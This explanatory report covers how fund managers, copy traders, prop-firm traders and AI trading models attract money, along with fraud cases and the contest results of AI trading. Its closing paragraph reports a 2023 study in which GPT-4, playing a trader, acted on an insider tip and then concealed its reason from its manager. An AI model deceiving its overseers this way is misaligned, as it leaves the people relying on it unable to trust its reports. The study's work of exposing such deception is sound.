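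The early money must have come from the essay and his contacts, because he had no record to show. Most of the growth in 2026 probably came from returns. On 24 July he reported a gain of 439% for the first half of the year. With that gain, a fund with $4 billion in January would have grown to $21.6 billion by the end of June without any new deposits.

The fund had reportedly gained 270% by the end of May, so it must have gained about 46% in June alone (5.39/3.70 = 1.46). A fund that can gain that much in a month can also lose that much, especially with borrowed money. Aschenbrenner asked investors for new money by 1 August, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. The fund sold most of its publicly traded holdings to Citadel on 30 July, after AI shares fell and its banks demanded more collateral. Anyone who had invested because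 of the July letter would have bought in at a very bad time.

The Decoder reports that the fund peaked at $45 billion, while Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness unwinds hedge fund with up to $24B* gives its size before the sale as $20 billion to $24 billion. The higher figure may include investments bought with borrowed money.

In November the fund still managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private companies, including an estimated $5 billion stake in the AI developer Anthropic. Aschenbrenner was considering raising more money in 2027, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The firm had grown from eight employees to about 30 and was looking for a chief risk officer, whom investors might have expected it to hire before the fund reached $20 billion.

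### An account from a multi-manager firm

Traders without a famous name can get a large sum faster from one multi-manager firm than from dozens of investors. The firm can hire them as employees, or let them set up their own business and trade a separately managed account. The firm keeps control of the money and sets limits on losses and position sizes.

These controls let the firm act on less evidence than an ordinary fund investor needs. If it gives a team $100 million and closes the account after a 5% loss, it risks about $5 million, or somewhat more if prices jump before it can sell. An investor who puts $20 million into a fund could lose all of it before the next withdrawal date.

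The manager also avoids much of the cost of starting a fund, because the firm keeps the account's records. But a manager with one client can lose the whole business in a day, and may not be able to advertise the account's returns to anyone else.

Some managers use these accounts as a first step. WorldQuant, which trades with computer models, managed money only for Millennium for years before raising money from other investors. In November 2026 Townie Wells, one of Jain Global's most successful managers, left to start his own fund with possible backing from Millennium, according to Hedgeweek's *Jain Global equities head exits to launch hedge fund*.

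There are no reliable public figures for how long a small team waits for such an account. Jain Global announced its deal with Millennium in April 2026 and expected to complete it in September, but that deal involved an entire firm. A small team could probably start within a few months, plus any non-compete period imposed by its former employer. As a rough guide to the sums involved, Jain Global's 50 teams had about $100 million each at the end of 2025.

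### Time and money raised

The first two rows below use the growth rates from the earlier table, so they describe managers whose results stay good. The third row is a rough estimate, and the remaining rows are reported figures.

| Case | Starting point | Time | Money | Main attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical: little-known manager | $10–25 million from friends and contacts | 4 to 6 years | About $43–55 million of new money, enough to break even | Returns |
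| Strong: manager with good contacts | $50 million | About 4 years | About $110 million of new money, for a fund of $200 million | Contacts, then returns |
| Strong: team backed by a multi-manager firm | No fund needed | Probably a few months, plus any non-compete period | About $100 million | Results at a former employer |
| Exceptional: ExodusPoint and Jain Global | Senior job at Millennium | Before the first trade | $8 billion and $5.3 billion | Reputation and contacts |
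| Exceptional: Situational Awareness | Hundreds of millions of dollars | About two years | Over $20 billion including gains, then over $10 billion after the July 2026 sale | An essay and contacts, then returns |

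## Can displayed returns attract money without a fund?

A trader who has no administrator, auditor or famous friends can let strangers copy their trades instead of starting a fund. Copy trading platforms record each trader's trades, show the returns and automatically repeat the trades in followers' accounts. Signal services tell subscribers what to buy or sell, and subscribers place the trades themselves. Signal providers often publish their own records instead of having a platform record their trades.

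### Copying a trader on eToro

eToro, a broker listed on Nasdaq, is one of the largest copy trading platforms. It had 4.39 million funded accounts and $20.8 billion of customers' assets at the end of September 2026, according to The Block's *eToro's Q3 profit plunges 74% as weaker crypto trading weighs on earnings* (2026). Those totals include customers who never copy anyone.

eToro users can copy only members of its Pro Investor program. To join, traders must have traded on the platform for two months, have $2,000 in their account, and provide their full name and a photograph of their face. eToro counts an account as funded only after the owner passes identity checks, according to its *Form 20-F*. Members must not lose more than 25% in a week or put more than half their portfolio in one position, but only 30% of their months have to be profitable. A search tool features traders according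 to their performance and how much other users engage with them.

A follower chooses a trader and an amount, at least $200 in the United States. eToro's *CopyTrader Guide* (2026) gives the example of a trader with $10,000, half in Microsoft and half in Bitcoin. A follower who puts in $1,000 gets $500 of each. If the trader later sells everything, eToro sells the follower's holdings too, without asking first. It usually combines the trader's order with the followers' orders, so everyone gets the same average price.

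The money stays in the follower's own account, and the trader cannot withdraw it. A follower can also stop at any time, without a fund's lock-up or notice period. The arrangement resembles the separately managed accounts that institutions use, except that eToro supplies both the trader's record and the follower's statements.

Followers pay no extra fee for copying. eToro pays the trader up to 1.5% a year of the money copied, whether or not the trades make a profit. The table compares this payment with the fees of a fund that gains 10% in the year and charges 2% of assets plus 20% of profits.

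| Money copied or invested | eToro's payment to the trader | Fund's fees |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| $400,000 | $6,000 | $16,000 |
| $10 million | $150,000 | $400,000 |
| $100 million | $700,000 | $4 million |

The first payment is higher than 1.5% because eToro pays qualifying traders at least $250 a month. The average funded account holds about $4,700, so reaching the $10 million threshold for the highest tier would require more than 2,100 average customers to commit everything they have on the platform. Payment at that level would still be a good income for one person, who does not need to pay for an administrator or an audit.

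### Hyperliquid's vaults

Hyperliquid is a crypto exchange that records trades on a public blockchain. Most of its customers trade perpetual futures, which are bets on a price that have no expiry date and usually involve borrowing. A trader can open a vault that pools other people's money, which makes it closer to a fund than eToro's service.

According to Hyperliquid's *For vault leaders (legacy)*, anyone can create a vault by choosing a name and description, depositing 100 USDC (a crypto token meant to be worth one dollar) and paying a 10,000 USDC fee. The listed steps include no identity check or minimum trading history. The vault's page shows its annual return, largest fall, open positions and past trades. According to *For vault depositors (legacy)*, depositors can withdraw after one day.

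The trader, called the leader, receives 10% of depositors' profits and must always own at least 5% of the vault. Suppose the leader owns $50,000 of a $1 million vault and makes a bet that is equally likely to gain or lose 50%.

| Result | Leader | Depositors |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 50% | +$72,500 | +$427,500 |
| Loss of 50% | −$25,000 | −$475,000 |
| Average | +$23,750 | −$23,750 |

The bet has no expected profit, but the leader can still expect to gain by making it. A larger stake would reduce this incentive. Hyperliquid now calls these vaults "legacy" and leaves new features to outside developers, according to its *HyperCore vaults (legacy)*.

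### Real returns that mislead

A trader on eToro or Hyperliquid would find it hard to invent trades as Madoff did, because the platform records them. But the trader can choose which record to show. eToro makes this harder by designating one verified account for each member. On Hyperliquid, opening eight vaults would cost $80,000 in fees. However, people can also copy ordinary Hyperliquid accounts, and a trader can open many of those under different addresses and advertise only the best.

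A trader can also earn steady gains by risking ruin. Suppose a strategy has a 98% chance of gaining 2% each week and otherwise loses everything, so its expected profit is about zero. After 26 weeks, 59 of every 100 traders using it would still be trading (0.98^26), each showing a gain of 67% and no losing week. The other 41 would have dropped out of the rankings. A follower who then picked a survivor would have a 41% chance of losing everything in the next 26 weeks.

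Such collapses are common on Hyperliquid. Peng (2026), in *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*, followed 10,395 accounts from Hyperliquid's public leaderboard that had held at least $25,000 before June 2025. Over the next 11 months, 2,621 of them, about one in four, fell more than 70% from their peak, mainly because of trading losses, and did not soon recover. The count leaves out three days when a market-wide crash hit many accounts at once. Peng studied accounts that people could have copied, and did not cover vaults or followers' actual losses.

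Followers would have had little warning. Peng looked for rising leverage, fewer stop-loss orders, and extra money added to losing bets. Of the 2,477 collapsed accounts with enough data, 69% showed none of these signs, and only 9% showed one before the account had fallen by 10%. A more elaborate detector caught 2% of the collapses and ranked accounts no better than chance. Peng's measure of leverage was crude, so better data might reveal more warnings. The result overturned his smaller study, in which the detector had looked useful because he had mistaken withdrawals for trading losses.

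Peng recommends a simple limit on losses instead. eToro's American customers have one, but by default it closes a copied position only after a 95% loss. A follower would still be invested after a 70% fall unless they had changed the setting.

### What draws followers and what they earn

Rankings may also encourage people to take more risk. Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer tested this in an experimental asset market in *Copy Trading* (2020). Participants who could see how successful others had been took significantly more risk than those who could not, and participants who could also copy others directly took even more. This makes sense because the top of a short-term ranking is full of people who took large risks and were lucky. The stakes in a laboratory are small, but the experiment can separate the effect of rankings from the possibility that risk-takers are more likely to join copy-trading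 platforms.

Popularity also seems to attract followers. *Popularity and Performance* (2014) studied 24,587 eToro users over 100 days in late 2011. It measured performance by the average daily return on trades closed in the previous five business days. The data supported the hypothesis that good performance attracts more new followers to traders who already have many. An early lucky streak could therefore keep attracting money long after it ended.

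Evidence on followers' returns is mixed. *Prospect Theory for Online Financial Trading* (2014) analysed 28.5 million trades by 81,300 people on a currency and commodities platform between 2010 and 2012. About two-thirds were automatic copies of another trader's trades. The copies made money about 83% of the time, more often than trades users chose themselves, and the researchers concluded that the copies also performed better overall. The 83% figure alone does not show that followers profited, because someone who wins $1 on 83 trades and loses $5 on 17 loses $2 in total. Traders who sell winners quickly and hold on to losers tend to have a record like this.

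Followers can also lose money while the trader they copy makes a profit. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) studied crypto tokens whose price rises automatically with each purchase and falls with each sale. Even followers who immediately copied a trade earned less than the trader, and some methods of choosing successful traders to copy led to losses.

Suppose a coin costs $1 and its price rises by a tenth of a cent for each coin bought. The trader buys 100 coins for $105, which pushes the price to $1.10. A follower then buys 100 coins for $115, and the price reaches $1.20. If the trader sells first, they receive $115 and make $10. The follower sells next, receives $105 and loses $10. The trader profits without any skill because the follower's purchase raised the price. eToro prevents this by giving everyone the same average price, unless the trader also buys in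 another account first.

The effect is less certain on ordinary exchanges, where new sellers can arrive before the follower trades. In October 2026, *Beyond Profit Rankings* tested copying on prediction markets, where people bet on events. Simulated copying gained about $44, while copying with real money lost about $3. On 18 positions that closed in both tests, each version lost about $3.20, so the simulated profit came from other trades. The sums are far too small to show whether copying is profitable, but they show that a real follower may not be able to get the simulated gain.

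### Advice, management or a tool

Regulators disagree about what kind of service copy trading is. EU regulators generally treat automatic copying as portfolio management if the customer doesn't approve each trade. The platform then needs permission to manage clients' investments and must check that the service suits each client. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority takes a similar view. According to Peng, a 2023 briefing from the European Securities and Markets Authority and a 2025 report from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, both stressed that followers know much less than the traders they copy.

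The United States has no separate licence for copy trading, so the classification depends on what the platform does. eToro tells its American customers that copying is "not an investment advice tool", arguing that customers choose whom to copy and that it recommends nobody and has no discretion over their accounts. This describes eToro's role reasonably well but not the trader's, since the trader decides what to buy. It also fits awkwardly with a program that features some traders in eToro's marketing and pays them according to how much money copies them. The European approach seems closer to what followers experience.

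### Platforms that are invented

A displayed record is only as reliable as the platform showing it. In December 2025 the SEC (2025) sued three supposed crypto trading platforms and four investment clubs, including one called AI Wealth, for allegedly taking at least $14 million. According to The Hacker News (2025), the operators advertised on social media, then posed as financial professionals in group chats and promised profits from AI-generated tips.

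A larger case followed on 29 October 2026, when the SEC sued BG Wealth Sharing and DSJ Exchange, alleging that they raised more than $130 million. BG Wealth called itself the world's largest hedge fund and claimed that its AI-generated trading signals were 99.6% accurate. DSJ was supposedly a separate exchange where investors used those signals. Both were Colorado companies run from abroad, according to the SEC's *Two Entities Charged in $130 Million Fraud Scheme* (2026).

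Investors sent crypto to wallets that the two firms controlled. Each day a self-proclaimed professor called Stephen Beard sent out signals, according to the *Investment Scam Tracker* kept by Washington State's financial regulator. The signals came with codes that investors pasted into DSJ's website or app. This supposedly added their money to a large short-term bet on the price of Bitcoin, according to *Washington State Department of Financial Institutions Takes Action*. The app then showed a profit. The SEC alleges that the trades, profits and balances were fabricated.

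Someone who follows an ordinary signal to buy Bitcoin at a certain time can check the result against public prices or try the trade on another exchange. BG Wealth's followers couldn't do this because its codes worked only on DSJ, so the sellers also controlled the evidence that the signals worked. Madoff's clients likewise depended on his brokerage for evidence of their returns.

*SEC alleges fake hedge fund forged seals to steal $130M* (Romero, 2026) reports that BG Wealth promised returns of at least 60% a month with "zero risk". Like other fake advisers, the firms backed their claims with false SEC filings and certificates.

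Recruitment rewards also attracted investors. Those who brought in others received commissions, bonuses and extra signals through a 12-level system, so they had a reason to persuade their friends and relatives. One promoter in California had about 5,000 people below them and opened an office. The money came from more than 223,000 blockchain addresses, an average of about $580 each, though one person can use several. The SEC says the operators returned no more than $25 million to investors.

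Some investors received payments, so a small test withdrawal could have succeeded. In late April 2026 BG Wealth began demanding that investors pay another 12% of their account's value before it would release any money, supposedly because of a regulatory audit. One investor paid $2,000 and got back $1,000. DSJ eventually blocked all withdrawals and told investors to deposit more money to move to a new platform.

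Alberta had already put BG Wealth on its caution list in January 2026 and issued an investor alert in February, according to the Alberta Securities Commission's *ASC issues cease-and-desist letters to prevent further harm* (2026). US authorities seized BG Wealth's website in April. The SEC's $130 million total covers only deposits from March to mid-June, so all of that money arrived after Alberta's first warning. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

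## Do firms that fund traders who pass a test provide real capital?

Unlike copy trading, which uses followers' own money, retail proprietary trading firms, or prop firms, offer to supply the money themselves. A trader who pays a fee and passes a trading test receives a "funded" account of up to $200,000 and keeps most of the profit. But at the firms described here, nearly all of these accounts are simulations. Successful traders do receive real payments, which come largely from fees.

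### What a trader buys

FTMO, a Czech firm, runs a two-stage test. According to The Desk's *FTMO 50K (2-Step Challenge)*, the $50,000 version costs $375. The trader must gain 10% without falling 10% below the starting balance or losing 5% in a day, then gain another 5% under the same limits. *FTMO Review 2026* (Soban, 2026) lists prices from €89 to €1,080, depending on account size, though the site that published it earns money from some of the companies it reviews.

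FTMO gives traders who pass its test what it calls a "simulated funded account". It says that all trading takes place with simulated capital, and that it pays traders up to 90% of their simulated profits in real money.

Topstep, an American firm, runs a similar test for futures traders. Topstep's *Think you can trade?* lists an account with $50,000 of buying power for $49 a month, plus $149 when the trader passes. The trader has to make $3,000 before losing $2,000, and no more than half of the profit can come from a single day. Traders who pass keep 90% of what they make afterwards, but TradersPost reports that the firm caps each payout at $5,000 or $6,000.

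An account's loss limit matters much more than its advertised size. A $50,000 account closes after a $5,000 loss at FTMO and a $2,000 loss at Topstep, so a trader can use only a small part of the $50,000.

### The odds of passing without skill

In a fair game, a trader's average profit is zero. If the trader stops after gaining a or losing b, and p is the chance of reaching the gain first, then:

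p × a − (1 − p) × b = 0, so p = b / (a + b)

In FTMO's first stage, the profit target and the loss limit are both 10%, so a trader with no skill and no trading costs has a 1/2 chance of passing. In the second stage, the target is 5% and the limit is 10%, so the chance is 2/3. Such a trader therefore passes both stages one time in three.

Real trades have costs, because the trader buys at a slightly higher price than they could sell at and may pay commission. Suppose every trade wins or loses 1% of the starting balance, and r is the chance of losing a trade divided by the chance of winning it. The chance of passing a stage becomes:

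p = (r^b − 1) / (r^(a+b) − 1)

The last column of the table estimates how much the firm will pay a trader who bought the $375 test, assuming that traders who pass withdraw every 4% gain, keep 80% of it and keep trading until they lose the account.

| Chance of winning each trade | Pass stage one | Pass stage two | Pass both | Average payments per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% (some skill) | 73% | 81% | 60% | $4,970 |
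| 50% (no skill, no costs) | 50% | 67% | 33% | $1,330 |
| 47.5% (no skill, modest costs) | 27% | 49% | 13% | $270 |
| 45% (no skill, high costs) | 12% | 33% | 4% | $45 |

The firm would lose money on unskilled traders if they had no trading costs. They would break even on average, so they would withdraw an average of $5,000 in profits before losing the $5,000 that the account allows. Their 80% share is $4,000, and a third of them get that far. Costs that cut their chance of winning from 50% to 47.5% are enough to make them profitable for the firm.

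The third row is close to what firms report. Best Prop Firms reports that 24.8% of traders pass the first stage of FundedNext's similar two-stage test and 43.2% of those pass the second, or about 11% overall. Track360's *Prop Trading Industry Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that traders pass between 5% and 14% of tests across the industry, and that only about 7% of buyers ever receive a payment. These figures are second-hand, and The Funded Edge's *Issue #002* says no major firm publishes audited pass rates.

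Costs alone could explain these rates, but other causes probably contribute. Some traders make large bets and hit the daily loss limit, some break other rules, and some give up. A patient trader can avoid hitting the daily limit by making small bets, but then needs more trades to reach the target and pays more in costs.

### What passing proves

If 5% of the people who buy a test have the skill in the table's first row and the rest have no skill, as in the third row, then about 30 skilled traders and 126 unskilled ones pass out of 1,000 buyers. About four out of five people with a funded account would therefore have no skill.

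Repeated attempts make a pass even weaker evidence of skill. Someone with a 13% chance of passing has a 43% chance of doing so at least once in four tries. If everyone in the example buys up to four tests, only about one in ten of those who pass is skilled.

Topstep's results look like those of traders with no skill. Ignoring costs, such a trader who had to make $3,000 before losing $2,000 would pass 40% of the time (2,000 / 5,000) if the loss limit were fixed. Topstep's limit rises as the account reaches new peaks, though reviewers disagree on whether it rises during the day or only at the end. If it followed every new peak, the chance would be about 22% (e^(−3,000/2,000)). According to PropTradingVibes, a review blog, traders passed 16.8% of Topstep's tests in 2025, but 51.8% of participants reached a funded level. A trader with a 16.8% chance on each attempt would have about a 52% chance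 of passing at least once in four attempts.

Few traders who passed the test went on to trade real money. In 2024, 28.3% of the people at Topstep's funded level received a payout, and 0.96% of those trading its first funded account, which is usually a simulation, moved up to a live account. PropFirm Escape Pod's *Topstep Review 2026* (2026) puts the live rate at 0.71% but doesn't specify which group that is a percentage of.

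A simulated record also has limited value elsewhere. The trades never moved a market price or needed a real buyer. A US adviser who advertised the returns would probably have to treat them as hypothetical. Multi-manager firms set similar loss limits, but they give teams real money and usually choose them based on their results at a previous employer.

### Where the money comes from

FTMO's corporate structure fits this description. TradeInformer found that some FTMO companies collect test fees, which appear to go to a parent company that then funds the rewards other companies pay to traders.

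FTMO's parent group had revenue of about $329 million in 2024, according to Finance Magnates' *FTMO's Parent Netted Over $62 Million on $329M Revenue in 2024* (2025). It spent $197 million on services, which included traders' payouts, the trading platform and marketing, so payouts were less than 60% of revenue. FTMO's chief executive said the firm had paid traders $450 million in ten years.

Returning clients now bring in close to 80% of FTMO's revenue, according to *FTMO Paid $422 Million for OANDA* (Shome and Adoni, 2026). Some may be successful traders buying a second account, but given the pass rates, many are probably people who failed and tried again.

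Topstep says it has paid out more than $1.4 billion in 15 years, with an average payout of $2,300. That average covers only people who were paid, so it is a poor guide to what a new customer should expect.

### My Forex Funds

The most important legal case involved My Forex Funds, a firm that Murtuza Kazmi started in Ontario in 2020. It told customers that "we only make money if you make money". In August 2023 the US futures regulator, the CFTC, sued Kazmi and his companies for fraud. CFTC (2023) alleged that the firm took the other side of almost every customer's trade, secretly gave customers worse prices, and found pretexts to close their accounts. A court froze the firm's assets and it stopped operating.

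According to Judge Quraishi's *Opinion* (2023), the business collected more than $310 million in fees from November 2021 and paid successful traders at least $159 million, or 51 cents for each dollar of fees. Of about 24,000 customers with so-called live accounts, no more than 100 ever had an order executed with an outside party, and that trading lost money overall. The firm widened the gap between buying and selling prices, delayed orders and filled some at worse prices. As the table above shows, even a small extra cost on each trade cuts payouts sharply.

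Kazmi's side argued that the simulator imitated a real market, that the firm did pay traders who succeeded, and that he was looking for "rockstar" traders who could profit in real markets. The judge answered that customers would have wanted to know that the firm lost money when they won. The findings were preliminary, so the CFTC needed only enough evidence to support its claims before a trial.

He still reduced the freeze to about $12 million, which was 8% of the $151 million the firm had kept. He accepted that 8% of customers had live accounts, where the alleged deception was clearest. But elsewhere he mentioned 24,000 live customers, which was 18% of the 135,000 total and would have meant a freeze of about $27 million.

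The case then collapsed because of the CFTC's own conduct. Its investigator had sworn that C$31.5 million went from the firm to an "unidentified Kazmi account". The money had gone to the Canadian tax authority, and Ontario's securities regulator had told the CFTC so 11 days before it sued. The CFTC repeated the false claim in September to defend the freeze. At a hearing in November, the investigator testified wrongly that he had learned the truth only after the lawsuit began.

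Linares, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to examine the matter, concluded that the CFTC had acted "willfully and in bad faith" (*Report and Recommendation of the Special Master*, 2025). In May 2025 Judge Kiel adopted his recommendation and dismissed the case permanently (*Order*, 2025). The CFTC put five employees on leave (Sikder, *In a Blow to the CFTC, US Court Throws Out My Forex*, 2025) and later had to pay over $3.1 million in legal fees (Reuters, *CFTC ordered to pay $3.1 million legal tab in My Forex*, 2025).

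An Ontario court ordered the return of most of the firm's remaining frozen assets in December 2025. The American dismissal punished the CFTC for misleading the court and did not decide whether the firm had misled its customers, though Kazmi called it a "total vindication" in MyForexFunds' *Ontario court orders unprecedented $80,000 costs award against Ontario Securities Commission* (2026). In February 2026 MyForexFunds (2026) promised to honour valid payout requests from August 2023.

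### Rules for software, identity and the firms themselves

FTMO allows traders to use automated programs, while some rivals ban full automation. Firms have good reason to restrict software that exploits a simulator's flaws. If simulated prices lag the real market by half a second, a program can buy at the old price just after the real price rises. The firm would then owe the trader real money for a profit that was impossible in the real market. My Forex Funds imposed longer delays and worse prices on customers it suspected of using banned strategies.

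Firms also check a trader's identity, generally before the first payout. Without this check, one person could buy many accounts under different names and make opposite bets in them. One account would fail while another passed, so the person could pass the test without skill or much luck. The check establishes who will receive the money, but not whether that person or a program chose the trades.

The legal status of the business is still uncertain. Today's General Counsel's *Proprietary Trading Lawsuit Dismissal Left Regulatory Questions Unresolved* (2025) notes that the My Forex Funds case was dismissed because of the CFTC's procedural failings. The court never finally decided whether a firm that sells simulated trading must register as a dealer. Quraishi's preliminary view was that it must, because customers placed orders, the firm took the other side, and customers risked their fees.

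The firms have changed more visibly than the law. FTMO now says its accounts are simulated. MyForexFunds, which once invited some customers on its website to start "trading real funds", now describes its product as "simulated capital". In 2025 FTMO bought OANDA, a regulated broker, for about $422 million. Finance Magnates reported that FTMO then became the only prop firm offering the popular MetaTrader 5 software in the United States, probably because of OANDA's licence.

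### Quantopian and Numerai

Two companies looked for trading models instead of traders. Quantopian, based in Boston, let anyone write a trading program and test it on old prices. It planned to invest real money in the best ones and pay their authors a share of the profits.

In 2016 Quantopian's researchers compared the back-tests of 888 of these programs with at least six months of later results. The Sharpe ratio in the back-test explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation below 0.16. The gap between back-test and later results tended to be bigger when an author had run more back-tests, as would happen if authors were keeping their luckiest versions. Volatility and the largest past loss predicted later results better than the Sharpe ratio did. Quantopian closed in 2020.

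Numerai, a San Francisco hedge fund, gives contributors disguised data on shares. It combines their predictions into a single model, which it uses to trade, rather than trying to pick one winner. Contributors can stake the company's crypto token on their predictions and lose some of it if the predictions do badly, so flooding the system with useless models is expensive.

Combining helps because errors partly cancel out. If each of n predictions has a correlation of ρ with the outcome, and their errors are unrelated, the average has a correlation of:

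ρ√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

With 100 predictions and a ρ of 0.02, this is about 0.2, ten times the ρ of any one prediction. The real improvement is smaller because contributors use the same data and make similar mistakes.

In 2025 Numerai announced that JPMorgan's asset management business had committed to invest up to $500 million in its fund. Numerai pays contributors for their predictions but gives them no capital to manage.

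## Could an AI raise money on a trading record?

Numerai buys predictions but keeps control of the money. An AI that managed a fund itself would need investors to believe its returns, whether they were real or made up. Since late 2025, several groups have let large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, trade with real or simulated money. Most of these models lost money, and the few good results cover too short a period to rule out luck.

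### Alpha Arena: real money, mostly lost

The best-known test is Alpha Arena, a contest run by the American startup Nof1. In its first season, which began on 18 October 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade crypto perpetual futures on Hyperliquid for 17 days. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), every model saw the same prices and instructions but no news. The models could take positions worth up to 20 times their stake, and no human could intervene.

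Sina's results and the founder's standings, published in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, match for the winners but not the losers.

| Model | Return, according to Sina | Return, from ForkLog's balances |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +5% | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% | −42% |
| Grok 4 | −45% | −58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% | −46% |
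| GPT-5 | −63% | −59% |
| All six together | −28% | −30% |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* also put GPT-5's loss at 63%. None of these accounts compares the models' results with the return from holding bitcoin.

Qwen made 43 trades in the season and Gemini made 238. Frequent trading with borrowed money is expensive. If each position is five times the size of the account, and buying and selling it costs 0.1% of its value in total, each trade costs 0.5% of the account. These costs would take 19% of the account after 43 trades and 70% after 238.

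Qwen's 22% return is very weak evidence of skill. A 17-day record needs an annualized Sharpe ratio above 9 to reach a t-statistic of 2 (2 / √(17/365)). Around 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) simulated random trading with similar borrowing and frequency, and about 10% of the random traders did as well as the best model. If six such traders traded independently, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of them did that well (1 − 0.9^6). After 27 October the market turned, and both models lost most of their gains within days.

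For the next season, from late November to early December 2025, Nof1 put $320,000 into 32 accounts. Eight models each traded tokens that track US technology shares in four parallel contests, which had different rules on risk and on whether models could see their rivals' results. Only six accounts made a profit, and the 32 together lost about a third of the money, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*.

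Grok 4.20 won, gaining 12% on average and making money in all four contests, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. The other seven models therefore made a profit in only two of their 28 accounts and together lost roughly 40% of their money. Grok's four profits are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same model traded the same shares in the same two weeks. Rankings also changed between seasons. Qwen, the earlier winner, made 1,418 trades in one contest and finished outside the top three.

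Other contests had similar results. Business Standard reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them. In every one, at least one model made money, but the median model was profitable in only two.

These contests may understate what AI can do. The models had little time, limited data and no access to the research or fast trading systems of a large hedge fund. Anyone whose AI did trade well would also have good reason to keep quiet about it. The investor Alexander Izydorczyk said that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while". But a secret record can't attract outside money, and Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Business Standard that the models "can't really make money by themselves" and need elaborate software around them.

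Nof1 raised $15 million in May 2026, after posts about its contests had drawn more than 50 million views. Its investors bought a stake in a company that plans to sell trading tools. They did not give their money to a model to trade.

### Thousands of accounts with users' money

People have already given money to AI traders that had no record. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day tournament in early 2026. Users put 4,984 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into 3,505 accounts, an average of about 1.4 ether each. A version of Qwen traded 12 memecoins, crypto tokens with little purpose beyond speculation, in every account. The tournament periodically eliminated the weakest coin, so some users may have seen it more as a game than an investment.

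Only 16.2% of the accounts ended in profit, and the median account kept 49% of its value. Users still withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, which suggests that larger accounts did better or traded less of their money. Each trade cost 2.3%, so an AI that bought and then sold with the whole account about 15 times would lose half of it to fees alone.

The same laboratory ran a second group of AI traders from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. They had lost $217,000 by late July, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. Over four days in August they made a profit on 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary Hyperliquid traders. That sample came from a leaderboard, so it may have overstated how well ordinary traders do, but the simulation also made the AI's results look better by ignoring some trading costs. The laboratory was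 reporting on its own product, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the losses.

Barton and colleagues also replayed 416 recorded situations with several leading models and could not detect a difference in the quality of their decisions. The users' settings mattered much more. Each step up on a five-point risk setting raised borrowing by a fixed amount on average, and the typical position was five times its collateral in both calm and volatile markets. A good record from such an account might therefore owe more to the user's choice of settings, or to luck, than to the AI.

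### Skill or a rising market

Back-tests allow longer comparisons, but a language model may have memorized what happened. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during parts of 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could have been chance.

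A test on past data can also use news before it was published. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% a trade when he matched headlines to prices by date, because this let it trade on some headlines that came out after the market had closed. When he matched them by time of publication, it lost 0.07% a trade.

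To avoid these problems, Wang's own test showed each headline only after publication and hid company names and dates in some runs. Six small and mid-sized models traded 56 large US shares through the 2020 crash, the 2022 bear market and most of 2026, for 91 runs. None had a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and common investment styles explained. The remaining return averaged −2.3% a year. In the runs with hidden names, the average model returned between −0.6% and 8.1% in 2026, compared with 12.1% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. In 2022 the models lost less than the market, mainly because they held a lot of cash.

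Runs of the same model that differed only in a random starting number ended an average of 5.2 percentage points apart. The models' picks did about as well as random shares from the same industry. Wang did not test the strongest models available. A single run's extra return had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year, which is large enough to hide real skill, so the average across all the runs is better evidence.

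*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. A simulated account at a broker gained 34.5% from March to August 2026, while the S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules that chose shares by their recent price trends, not on the language models' advice, and it had a bigger fall than the fund along the way. A simple trend-following rule also beat every model in Wang's 2026 test, with a gain of 19.0%, so price trends probably explain the account's result better than AI does.

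### A record inside a large firm

The strongest evidence that AI can attract money comes from Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge fund firms. In late 2023 it started a fund that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning. The fund had raised more than $5 billion by January 2026, NDTV Profit reported. KSL's *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say* put the fund's return at 13.2% a year from its launch to September 2026 and its size at over $4.5 billion. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

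The public figures don't include the fund's volatility. If it were 10% a year and government bills paid 4%, the Sharpe ratio would be about 0.9 and the t-statistic about 1.5, so the returns could still be luck. Bridgewater also had a 50-year history, existing clients and an 80-person team working on the AI, so a new firm with the same returns would have raised far less.

### Trading models that hid what they did

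Investors would also have to decide whether to believe an AI's explanation of its trades. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* describes a 2023 test in which Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, made GPT-4 a trader at an imaginary firm. The model was under pressure to perform and had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It received a secret tip about a merger, traded on it, and then hid the real reason from its manager, though nobody had told it to lie.

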